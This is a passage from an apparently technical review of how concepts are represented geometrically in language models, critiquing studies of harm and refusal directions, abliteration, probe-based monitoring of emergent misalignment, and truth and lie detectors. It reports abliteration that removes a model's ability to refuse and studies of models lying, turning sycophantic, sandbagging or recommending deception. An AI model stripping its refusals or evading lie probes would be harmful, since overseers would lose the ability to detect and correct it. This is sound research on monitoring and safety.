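Near-perpendicular concepts are also weak evidence. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same whitening to invented categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These were nearly perpendicular too, as were joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. The pattern appeared even with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have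 a cosine of about 0.016, so a small cosine can arise by chance, whatever the concepts mean.

The departures from perpendicularity may be more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared 28 pairs of European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They accept that whitening alone can produce near-perpendicular directions, but found that the remaining overlaps followed known relationships between languages, which random directions wouldn't explain. They also found that the languages of each family form the corners of a simplex, a generalised triangle. That result is less persuasive because Golechha and colleagues also found simplices for nonsense categories. Steering along the language directions shifted the relative scores of words but gave limited control over the generated text.

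### Two different covariances

K differs from C, the covariance matrix of the hidden states, because K depends only on the model's vocabulary, while C depends on which texts a researcher runs. If someone makes the final hidden states ten times as long in one direction and shrinks the unembedding vectors to compensate, the variance along that direction rises by a factor of 100 in C and falls by a factor of 100 in K. The whitened cosine between safety and reasoning directions used C, so it was not a causal inner product.

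The causal inner product gives a step δ in the final hidden state the squared length δᵀKδ. The step changes each token's score by u(y)·δ, and the squared length is the variance of these changes across the vocabulary. A step along a direction with little variance in C can be long by this measure if it changes some tokens' scores much more than others'.

In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng apply this measure to hidden states at other layers. They take the difference between the hidden states of contrasting prompts, divide each difference by its length (either the ordinary length or one based on K), and add up the results. This makes the method usable for concepts such as truthfulness. But K describes how the output layer uses a vector, and a middle layer's output passes through many more layers before reaching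 the output layer.

Even at the output, one fixed K is only an approximation, because score changes don't translate directly into probability changes. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure distance by how much the predicted distribution changes. For a small step, the divergence between the old and new distributions is roughly:

divergence ≈ ½ δᵀK(z)δ

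K(z) is again a covariance of the unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by its current probability. If a model is nearly certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", K(z) has almost no variance along the male-to-female direction, and a small step in that direction hardly changes the output. The same step could change the output a lot in another context. The directions that most affect the output therefore change from token to token, and K(z) is often close to rank-deficient when C is not.

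### How later layers measure the hidden state

Under RMSNorm, if r is the root mean square of the coordinates, g the learned gains and W the next weight matrix, each layer computes:

W(g ⊙ h) / r

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 and a gain of 0.01 therefore reaches W with the same spread as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a gain of 1. The variance of the raw hidden states can be a poor guide to what the layer receives, and W may then enlarge or remove any direction.

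Dividing by r isn't a linear map, because r differs between tokens, so the invariance argument doesn't fully apply. Suppose a coordinate is 0.99 for dishonest answers and 1.01 for honest ones. If r varies by 10% from token to token, so do the normalised values, which is enough to obscure the 2% gap between the groups. Groups on opposite sides of zero stay separate, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

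A common offset can also solve it. If every hidden state has the same value c along some direction, normalisation changes that value to c/r, which a layer can use as a reference. A threshold of b before normalisation becomes b/r, which is b/c times the reference. The common offset is the part of anisotropy that raises the average cosine, so that part can help preserve a linear encoding.

A very large coordinate, however, makes every other signal smaller. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, a single value of 100 makes r about 1.6 if the rest are small, so the honesty signal of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0064. A probe can compensate with large weights. To use the signal at a strength of 1, the model would need a gain and weight that together multiply it by about 156.

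## Where concept directions lie, from word meanings to harm

Stretching a space can't remove a linear encoding, but it affects whether a concept's direction has high or low variance. Concept directions for word meanings lean slightly towards directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little. Studies of harm, refusal and character traits have mostly measured angles between directions instead. These angles depend on how the space is scaled, so whitening could change some of these studies' conclusions.

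### Word concepts and the unembedding spectrum

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) measured where concept directions lie in 17 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The models range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and include Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. Each of the 27 concepts is a contrast between paired words. Ten of the concepts involve verb forms, six involve other grammar, seven involve meaning, and four involve translation.

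The study ranks directions by the covariance of the unembedding vectors, K, which also defines the causal inner product. It doesn't use C, the covariance of the hidden states. "Low variance" here therefore means that a step in that direction changes the output scores relatively little. For a concept direction v and the principal directions uᵢ of K, the share of v that lies along each one is:

energyᵢ = (v·uᵢ)² / ‖v‖²

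Acharya and colleagues added up a concept's energy, starting from the highest-variance direction, and plotted it against the accumulated variance. If the energy is proportional to the variance, the curve follows the diagonal. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative value means the energy lies mostly in low-variance directions.

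They found concept directions in three ways. The first took the mean difference between the final-layer hidden states of paired words. The second used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The third used the weights of linear probes.

| Type of direction | Models | Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | All 17 | −0.28 on average |
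| Random direction | All 17 | −0.16 to −0.28 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24, −0.28, −0.19 |
| Probe weights | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B | −0.17, −0.19 |
| Difference between paired unembedding vectors | 11 | +0.09 on average |

The mean differences have a negative average in every model, but −0.28 overstates the effect because random directions also give negative values. A random direction has about equal energy along every principal direction, so the top 10% of those directions contain about 10% of its energy. In the two Gemma 2 models, the top 10% account for roughly 40 to 52% of the variance, so a random direction's curve is far below the diagonal at that point. Any skewed spectrum pulls a random direction's curve below the diagonal to some degree.

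Acharya and colleagues therefore also compared concepts with random directions of the same length in the same model. The concepts' Gini deviation was on average 0.08 lower than that of the random directions, so about 0.20 of the 0.28 comes from the shape of the spectrum. Concepts lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B.

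The other two methods add little support. The paper tests their values against zero, but they all fall within the range that random directions produced across the 17 models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185 and random directions averaged −0.175. Probes on Gemma-2-9B had accuracy close to chance.

The result for mean differences is fairly stable. The average stayed between −0.27 and −0.37 when Acharya and colleagues subtracted the mean unembedding vector, weighted tokens by frequency, or used the input embeddings instead. Fifteen other categories of meaning, such as animals and their young, also averaged −0.28. Two instruction-tuned models gave nearly the same values as their base versions.

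Whitening with K gives every direction equal variance, so it would remove this finding. The finding is about how models scale their vectors and is not evidence about whether they encode these concepts linearly.

### The opposite pattern in the vocabulary

One can also compute a concept direction from the vocabulary alone, by averaging differences between unembedding vectors, such as u("queen") − u("king"). These directions tend towards high variance. In four models, they had an average Gini deviation of about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for differences between random pairs of tokens.

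Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model rotates concepts into low-variance directions as it processes text. Consistent with this, the average Gini deviation of the mean differences fell from −0.01 at the embedding layer to −0.17 after the first transformer layer and −0.28 at the end.

Part of the contrast could have a simpler cause. The less unembedding vectors differ along a direction, the farther the final hidden state must move along it to produce the same change in scores. Mean differences could therefore be large in the directions where vocabulary contrasts are small, even without any rotation.

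The study began as a test of whether the causal inner product helps transfer concepts between languages. Acharya and colleagues whitened the concept vectors of two languages with K and looked for the rotation that best matched them. They repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances along random directions. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, real whitening beat the unwhitened method 50.3% of the time and fake whitening beat it 51.0% of the time, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.95). Neither kind of whitening helped noticeably, which is evidence against using K for this task but doesn't refute the causal inner product as a description of the output layer.

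### Whether the low-variance part matters

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the two ends of the spectrum have different roles. From each concept's vector, they took the part along the top 10% of principal directions of K and the part along the bottom 10%. They added each part separately to the hidden states at four depths and measured the perplexity of five models on ten Wikipedia passages. For each model, the table gives the setting in which the effects of the two parts differed most consistently across the 27 concepts.

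| Model | Steering strength | Perplexity increase, high-variance part | Perplexity increase, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The high-variance part did significantly more damage in four of the five models, all except Mistral-7B. However, these figures exclude every setting in which either part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, a limit Acharya and colleagues chose after seeing the results. Only 13 of the 30 settings remained. Seven of them showed a significant difference, and in all seven the high-variance part did more damage. The low-variance part did significantly more damage in only one of the excluded settings, where it had raised perplexity by 197,000%.

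The exclusion is reasonable, because we can learn little about interference by comparing two ruined models. But the experiment doesn't show that low-variance steering is better. A vector could do less damage because it has a weaker effect overall, and Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the low-variance part still changes the concept as strongly.

They also trained probes to identify parts of speech from each end of the spectrum. On English text, probes on the high-variance end were more accurate in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Probes on the low-variance end were more accurate in the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, and in both models tested on Chinese. Probes on the full hidden state reached 78 to 86% accuracy, compared with 51 to 64% for either end alone, so most of the spectrum carries information about grammar.

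All these concepts are properties of single words. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to abstract concepts such as honesty, sarcasm or planning.

### A harm direction in small models

Harm is closer to a value than verb tense is. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a direction for harm in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models were the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions from each of four families. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that its layers can no longer write along the refusal direction.

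Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, after removing final punctuation. The harmful requests had all ended in a full stop and most of the ordinary ones hadn't, so punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly. The main method summarises a prompt by taking the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. The model does not compute this vector, and the vector's values tend to grow with the length of the prompt.

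Llorente-Saguer optimised a direction to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Its average AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.982. The mean-difference direction was only 9° away on average and reached 0.975. But with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the optimised direction caught 80% of harmful prompts and the mean-difference direction caught 71%. The optimised direction also had an average AUROC of at least 0.96 on two harm benchmarks not used for fitting, even against harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

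The harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the first principal direction of the harmless prompts, at an average angle of 81.7°, but it was even closer to perpendicular to a random vector, at 88.1°. The cosine of 81.7° is 0.14, about four times the cosine of 88.1°, so harm overlaps with the main direction of variation more than a random vector would. The 81.7° angle is therefore not evidence that harm lies in a low-variance direction. A direct test would compare the variance of harmless prompts along the harm direction with the average variance over all directions.

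Geometry did affect detection in one model family, Qwen2.5. In layers 2 to 20, the AUROC of both directions fell below 0.80, while a method that scored prompts by their angle to a fitted direction stayed above 0.95. Ranking by angle is equivalent to ranking by a linear score after scaling every vector to length one, so harm remained linearly readable. Differences in vector length may have obscured it, although Llorente-Saguer didn't test the cause.

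The study also removed the mean difference from the data and fitted a new direction. AUROC fell to an average of 0.60 in the four instruction-tuned models, which Llorente-Saguer interprets as evidence that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. However, removing the mean difference gives the two fitting groups the same average score along every direction, so AUROC could drop sharply even if the model represented harm along many correlated directions.

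Llorente-Saguer didn't whiten the data. Whitening would leave the accuracy of the best linear readout unchanged, but it could change all of these angles. It would also make the comparison with the first principal direction meaningless, because whitened data has the same variance in every direction.

### Why harm and refusal can have different directions

Harm is a property of a request, and refusal is a property of the response. Models trained to be safe usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the two occur together. Suppose harm adds a vector f to the hidden state and an upcoming refusal adds r. If a model refuses every harmful prompt in a dataset and no harmless one, the mean difference between the two groups is:

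Δ = f + r

No analysis of those prompts alone could separate f from r. Separating them requires cases where either harm or refusal is present without the other, or an intervention that changes only one of them.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal. Removing it from the hidden states stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Llorente-Saguer found that harm was still easy to detect in abliterated models, which have been modified to suppress refusal, with AUROC within 0.007 of the instruction-tuned versions. Detection also worked in base models, which have had no safety training. A model can therefore encode harm without the mechanism that makes it refuse. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by steering three instruction-tuned models. Harm and refusal could be read at different tokens and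 affected behaviour separately.

Fine-tuning can also separate the two. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter one. A probe for harmful prompts still reached 98% accuracy in both, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The paper concludes that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. However, they still refused most harmful requests, so the decision to refuse may instead now come later, while they write out their reasoning.

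Llorente-Saguer also reports an angle of about 73° between the harm and refusal directions in four instruction-tuned models. This is weaker evidence, because both directions came from contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction used the last token of each prompt, while the harm direction used the largest values across the request, so the angle may reflect this difference in method instead of a difference between concepts. Each direction also detected harm well in the other's vectors, with average AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. Even with a single method, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 73° in Gemma-3, compared with 17° to 39° in the other families.

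### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, which doesn't rule out others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) describes two later findings. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions. In 2026, Joad and colleagues extracted directions for eleven categories of refusal. Steering along any of them was about equally effective at producing refusals, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

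Khindkar and Povarova studied two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google: refusing harmful requests and declining to answer questions such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they trained a linear classifier at layer 20 to distinguish the prompts from neutral questions. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75°.

The angle is unreliable because it comes from ten prompts per category in a space with 3,584 coordinates, where a huge range of directions separates the groups perfectly. The classifier's direction for harmful requests was 47° from the mean difference computed from the same prompts, so changing the method alone produced a large angle.

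Their interventions are better evidence. They removed the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely associated with each category:

- Removing the features for harmful requests lowered the refusal rate on those requests from 100% to 55%. The rate for questions about the model itself stayed at 100%.
- Removing the features for questions about the model lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 100% to 35%. The rate for harmful requests fell only to 95%.

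Strengthening the harm features on 50 harmless questions made the model refuse eight of them. One reply began, "I cannot provide specific instructions on how to learn Spanish." Strengthening random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts.

Khindkar and Povarova then added the mean difference for harmful requests while the model answered questions about itself. The model mostly kept refusing, but its wording changed. Phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same length gave 1.1 to 2.2. In the reverse experiment, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.2 to 2.8 in responses to harmful requests. They regard the first effect as much stronger. Its absolute increase is larger, but the second increase is larger relative to its starting point, and the two experiments counted different phrases.

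These results suggest that refusal directions share a component that makes the model refuse and also have components specific to the reason for refusing. If so, a direction averaged over many harmful prompts would control refusal well but still mix the shared component with several reason-specific ones. Whitening could change the 75° angle, but it wouldn't change what happened when Khindkar and Povarova removed features or added vectors.

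### Trait scores that drift together

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

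Each direction is the difference between the mean hidden state under system prompts that encourage a trait and the mean under prompts that discourage it. During fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues ran each model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the hidden states, and took the dot product of that average with each direction. The changes in the seven resulting scores form a drift vector. With four datasets and three random seeds, each model had 12 final drift vectors.

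The table gives the share of variation along the first principal direction of the drift.

| Model | Hidden-state drift | Trait scores | Trait scores after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 85% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 99.6% | 98% |
| All four together | not applicable | 79% | 57% |

Across all four models, drift along the main direction mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. These scores would move together somewhat anyway, because the trait directions overlap. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real drift with random vectors of the same lengths, the first component for all models together explained 54.5% of the variance at the 95th percentile. The observed 79% is well above this, but the comparison shows that the method itself partly produces the single dominant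 component.

The whitening in the table corrects only for this overlap. If G holds the cosines between the seven trait directions and s is the vector of score changes, the corrected scores are:

s̃ = G^(−1/2) s

This gives the drift perpendicular coordinates within the space that the seven directions span, but it doesn't equalise the variance of the hidden states. If one high-variance direction influenced all seven traits and the drift, it would still dominate. Ruling that out would require whitening with C, the covariance of the hidden states, measured before fine-tuning.

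The first column avoids the overlap problem because it uses no trait directions. Random drift gave at most 13 to 24% in that column at the 95th percentile, so real drift is clearly more concentrated. But this comparison treats all directions as equally likely, which they aren't in an anisotropic space. Nghiem and colleagues also note that five components explain at least 97% of the hidden-state drift. This is less surprising given that four datasets can produce only about four distinct drifts if different seeds give similar results.

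The strongest evidence that the trait directions matter is that they help predict misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained a model to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven scores, then tested it on three new datasets. It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, meaning saved versions that gave more than 6% misaligned answers. When the seven traits were replaced with unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, it missed 36.9%, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. Whitening the hidden states could change these error rates, but it is unlikely to account for such large gaps.

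The "honesty" score evidently responds to much more than honesty. A monitor that used only this score missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, although many of the datasets involved harmful advice rather than lying. Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven directions as separate measures of behaviour.

### Reasoning against safety

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* deals more directly with whitening. It attributes the loss of safety after reasoning training to two opposed directions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the whitened cosine between them turns negative at layer 4 and reaches −0.75 at layer 26. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it falls no lower than −0.23.

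The safety direction is the mean difference in representations between refusing and complying with 520 harmful requests, recorded at the end of each response. Every refusal uses the same two sentences, so the direction may partly reflect their wording. The reasoning direction contrasts correct reference solutions with the model's own wrong answers, so the two sets differ in who wrote them as well as in correctness. Whitening can't remove either the wording problem or the authorship problem.

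We can't tell whether whitening changes the conclusion without comparing the whitened cosines with ordinary ones. The other evidence for opposed directions is mixed. If better reasoning moved hidden states away from safety, fine-tuning on reasoning should shift them in the negative direction on harmful prompts. In the larger model, it did so in every layer examined, with an average shift of −7.1. In the smaller model, the shifts varied in sign and averaged −0.01. Fine-tuning on reasoning made safety worse without harming reasoning in these two models, but not in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

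The practical result doesn't depend on whitening, because the paper's training penalty applies to movement along the unwhitened safety direction. The penalty brought the share of harmful requests fulfilled back to 10% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one. In the smaller model, penalising seven layers wasn't enough, because the shift persisted in later layers, and safety recovered only when the penalty covered 14. These results show that limiting movement along this direction protects refusals, and it would do so whether or not the direction is opposed to reasoning.

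### Schwartz's circle of human values

Psychology offers a more detailed prediction of how values relate to each other. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz proposed that basic human values form a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, power lies opposite universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. *Steering Geometry* (2026) examines whether steering vectors for these values have the same arrangement in language models, and whether the answer depends on how researchers extract the vectors. Researchers had mostly judged a steering vector by whether it changed the intended behaviour, which doesn't show how several vectors relate to each other.

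Anisotropy matters for this test because the prediction is about angles. Suppose each value's vector is the average hidden state on texts about that value minus the average on neutral texts. All the vectors may then share a component for talking about values in general. If this component is large, even opposing values such as power and universalism will have a positive cosine. Subtracting the average of all the value vectors removes the shared component and could reveal the circle.

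If the centred vectors lie in a plane, whitening would instead turn their circle into an ellipse, as would any invertible matrix. The angles between neighbouring values would change, but opposite values would remain opposite and the order around the centre would stay the same, though its direction might reverse. Order and opposition are therefore better tests of Schwartz's theory than exact angles. Real vectors also differ outside the plane, and whitening can enlarge those differences until the two leading principal directions no longer show the circle.

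## The geometry of truth and honesty directions

Linear probes can distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly when the test data resembles their training data, but many fail on new kinds of lies. The choice of training examples explains most of these failures. Uneven variance in the hidden states mainly distorts comparisons between probes.

### The truth of a statement and the honesty of a speaker

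In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that true and false factual statements differ along a single direction, which they found by subtracting the average representation of false statements from that of true ones. Later work showed that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", could fail on negated ones. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions. True statements always lie on the same side along the first direction, while true and false statements swap sides along the second when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of the two directions, and adding negated statements to the training data separates them.

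*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that factual truth becomes readable early in the network but separates from negation only in the middle layers. It also finds that truth probes can drop to chance accuracy on statements that require counting more than two items in a list.

Honesty depends on belief, so a truth direction isn't automatically an honesty direction. *The Geometry of Lies* treats a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. By this standard, "I do not know the answer" can be a lie in one conversation and honest in another. The format of the training text also matters. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the truth probe from Marks, Bürger and their colleagues was trained on bare factual statements and can perform poorly in chats.

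### Transfer between kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests how far a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. It uses four groups of data:

- Five truth types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 claims each, half of them false. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each followed by a judgement that the action is or isn't wrong.
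- Sycophantic lying. The model first answers a science question on its own, then sees it again with a biography of an expert who proposes an answer. Switching to the expert's answer counts as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert proposes the model's original answer, so the model agrees with the user in both cases.
- Expectation-inverted lying. The prompt begins, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user now expects false statements, so true ones count as lies.
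- Three existing tests in which the model writes its own deceptive answers: insider trading, role-play, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

The main experiments used logistic regression probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's layer 33 hidden states, averaged over each response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes also transferred well among the five truth types. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, barely better than guessing.

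A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. One linear readout can therefore detect every kind of lie in the study, even though probes trained on one kind miss others. But the joint probe was trained on labeled examples of every kind it was tested on, so this doesn't show that broad training lets a probe detect unfamiliar kinds.

*The Geometry of Lies* offers a harder test with the same model and six datasets. At layer 40, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. Training on every dataset except the one being tested raised the average to 0.850. Much of the remaining difficulty came from one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Excluding it raised the averages to 0.758 and 0.915. More varied training data therefore also helps probes detect unfamiliar lies, though not all of them.

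### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. It trained a probe on all domains, removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider-trading examples, and the next four directions also worked across domains. After these shared directions were removed, new probes trained on each domain separately still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

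The study also used a method called LEACE to erase the linear information about one truth type at a time. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they no longer transferred to some domains while still transferring to others. This suggests that some directions are shared by a few kinds of truth but not all. The "spectrum" in the title refers to this range from general to specific directions.

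A direction that works in only one dataset might track how the claims in that dataset were worded rather than a special kind of truth, because a language model wrote most of the false claims by altering true ones. The study acknowledges that its generated data may contain misleading features of this kind.

Steering Llama-3.1-8B with these directions had small effects. The study added each direction at layer 15 and measured the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer to a factual question and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions from single domains raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the sycophancy direction lowered it further. The general direction drew partly on sycophancy data, so it may be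 a blend that detects many lies without matching anything the model uses to recall facts.

Training a model to be a chat assistant also changes how these directions relate to each other. Probes trained on all the truth types except ethical scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The study suggests that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational, and in two Qwen models the difference appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

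### A cosine weighted by covariance

The ordinary cosine between two probes was a poor guide to transfer. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore uses a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. If wA and wB are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, then:

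weighted cosine = wAᵀΣwB / (√(wAᵀΣwA) · √(wBᵀΣwB))

For example, suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights wA = (1, 5) and wB = (1, −5). The ordinary cosine makes them look nearly opposite:

(1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

The weighted cosine multiplies the first term by 100:

(100 − 25) / (100 + 25) = 0.60

The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, so it typically moves each probe's score by about 10, while the second moves it by about 5. The first coordinate has the larger effect and moves both scores in the same direction, so the scores tend to rise and fall together.

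The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Unlike with the ordinary cosine, stretching the space and adjusting both probes to match does not change it. It uses Σ because it compares probe weights, whereas the earlier whitened cosine between safety and reasoning directions used the inverse of Σ because it compared displacements.

Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The study attributes the gap to a skewed spectrum, in which a small share of the directions holds most of the variance. Its data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, or fewer than 200 according to its appendix. Two probes can therefore have very different weights along the thousands of directions with little variance and still give similar scores.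 The common offset has no effect here, because a covariance matrix leaves out the mean.

### How much of the result is mathematics

Suppose probe A is trained on one dataset and probe B on another, and a researcher tests both on B's dataset. If B separates the two classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly equivalent to the labels. The weighted cosine is then roughly the correlation between A's scores and the labels. AUROC also measures how well A's scores match those labels, so the two measures are bound to rise together.

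Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived the relationship. Let s be the gap between A's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within each class. For classes of equal size with normally distributed scores:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second formula assumes that B separates the classes by a wide margin. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line:

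| Gap s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

This derivation is not specific to truth or to language models. Ying and colleagues also found an R² of at least 0.93 for probes that classify gender, sentiment and topic. In the original study, simulations with artificial data gave an R² of at least 0.95, even when the data had no preferred direction. The fit weakens when the assumptions fail. If B is a mean difference instead of a logistic regression probe, R² drops to 0.79.

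A separate team found a weaker fit in *The Geometry of Lies*, where the weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary cosine. The plain correlation between a probe's scores and the labels predicted transfer better than either, at 0.93.

The R² of 0.98 is therefore mostly a consequence of scoring both probes on the same data. The experiment's finding about models is limited to which pairs of domains have a high or low weighted cosine. Researchers also can't use the measure to predict failure on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing it requires labeled examples of that lie, which they could use to test the probe directly.

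In a follow-up test, Ying and colleagues replaced the full covariance with each coordinate's own variance, and R² on the truth datasets fell from 0.98 to 0.44, the same as for the ordinary cosine in their tests. The correlations between coordinates therefore matter. Rogue dimensions alone don't explain why the ordinary cosine fails, since this simpler weighting would have corrected for them.

### Whether deceptive states are less stable

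Deceptive answers may occupy narrower and less stable regions than honest ones. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave several open models dilemmas in which honesty had a stated downside, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option, so the experiment measures whether they recommend deception, not whether they lie.

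Rewording the dilemma, resampling the answer and adding noise to the hidden states each reversed deceptive choices more often than honest ones. However, the models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases, which alone could produce much of this asymmetry. If every dilemma had an 80% chance of an honest answer, a second sample would reverse 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones, whatever the geometry of the representation space.

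In a more direct test, Yuan and colleagues moved gradually between pairs of final-layer hidden states that led to the same choice. In Gemma-3-12B, the probability of that choice stayed above 0.5 along all 192 honest paths but only 161 of 192 deceptive ones. In Qwen-3-4B, it stayed above 0.5 along every path of both kinds. With strong noise, it did so along 90% of honest paths and 85% of deceptive ones.

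They interpret the drops in Gemma as holes in the deceptive region or gaps between separate islands. But if the blended vectors went straight to the output layer, the model can't have switched to the honest option along the way. Apart from division by a positive number, each token's score is linear in the final hidden state, so a token with the highest score at both ends of the path also has the highest score in between. Its probability can fall only if many other tokens gain probability at once.

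Deceptive states in Gemma-3-12B also had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with each other, compared with 0.94 for honest states. This suggests that deceptive states are more scattered, although a shared offset could account for much of both figures. The experiments support the claim that deceptive recommendations are easier to reverse, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the regions these states occupy. Scattered states can still all lie on one side of a probe's boundary.

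### Truth or the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a truth probe's training data alone can make it appear to fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two answers are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to 1.

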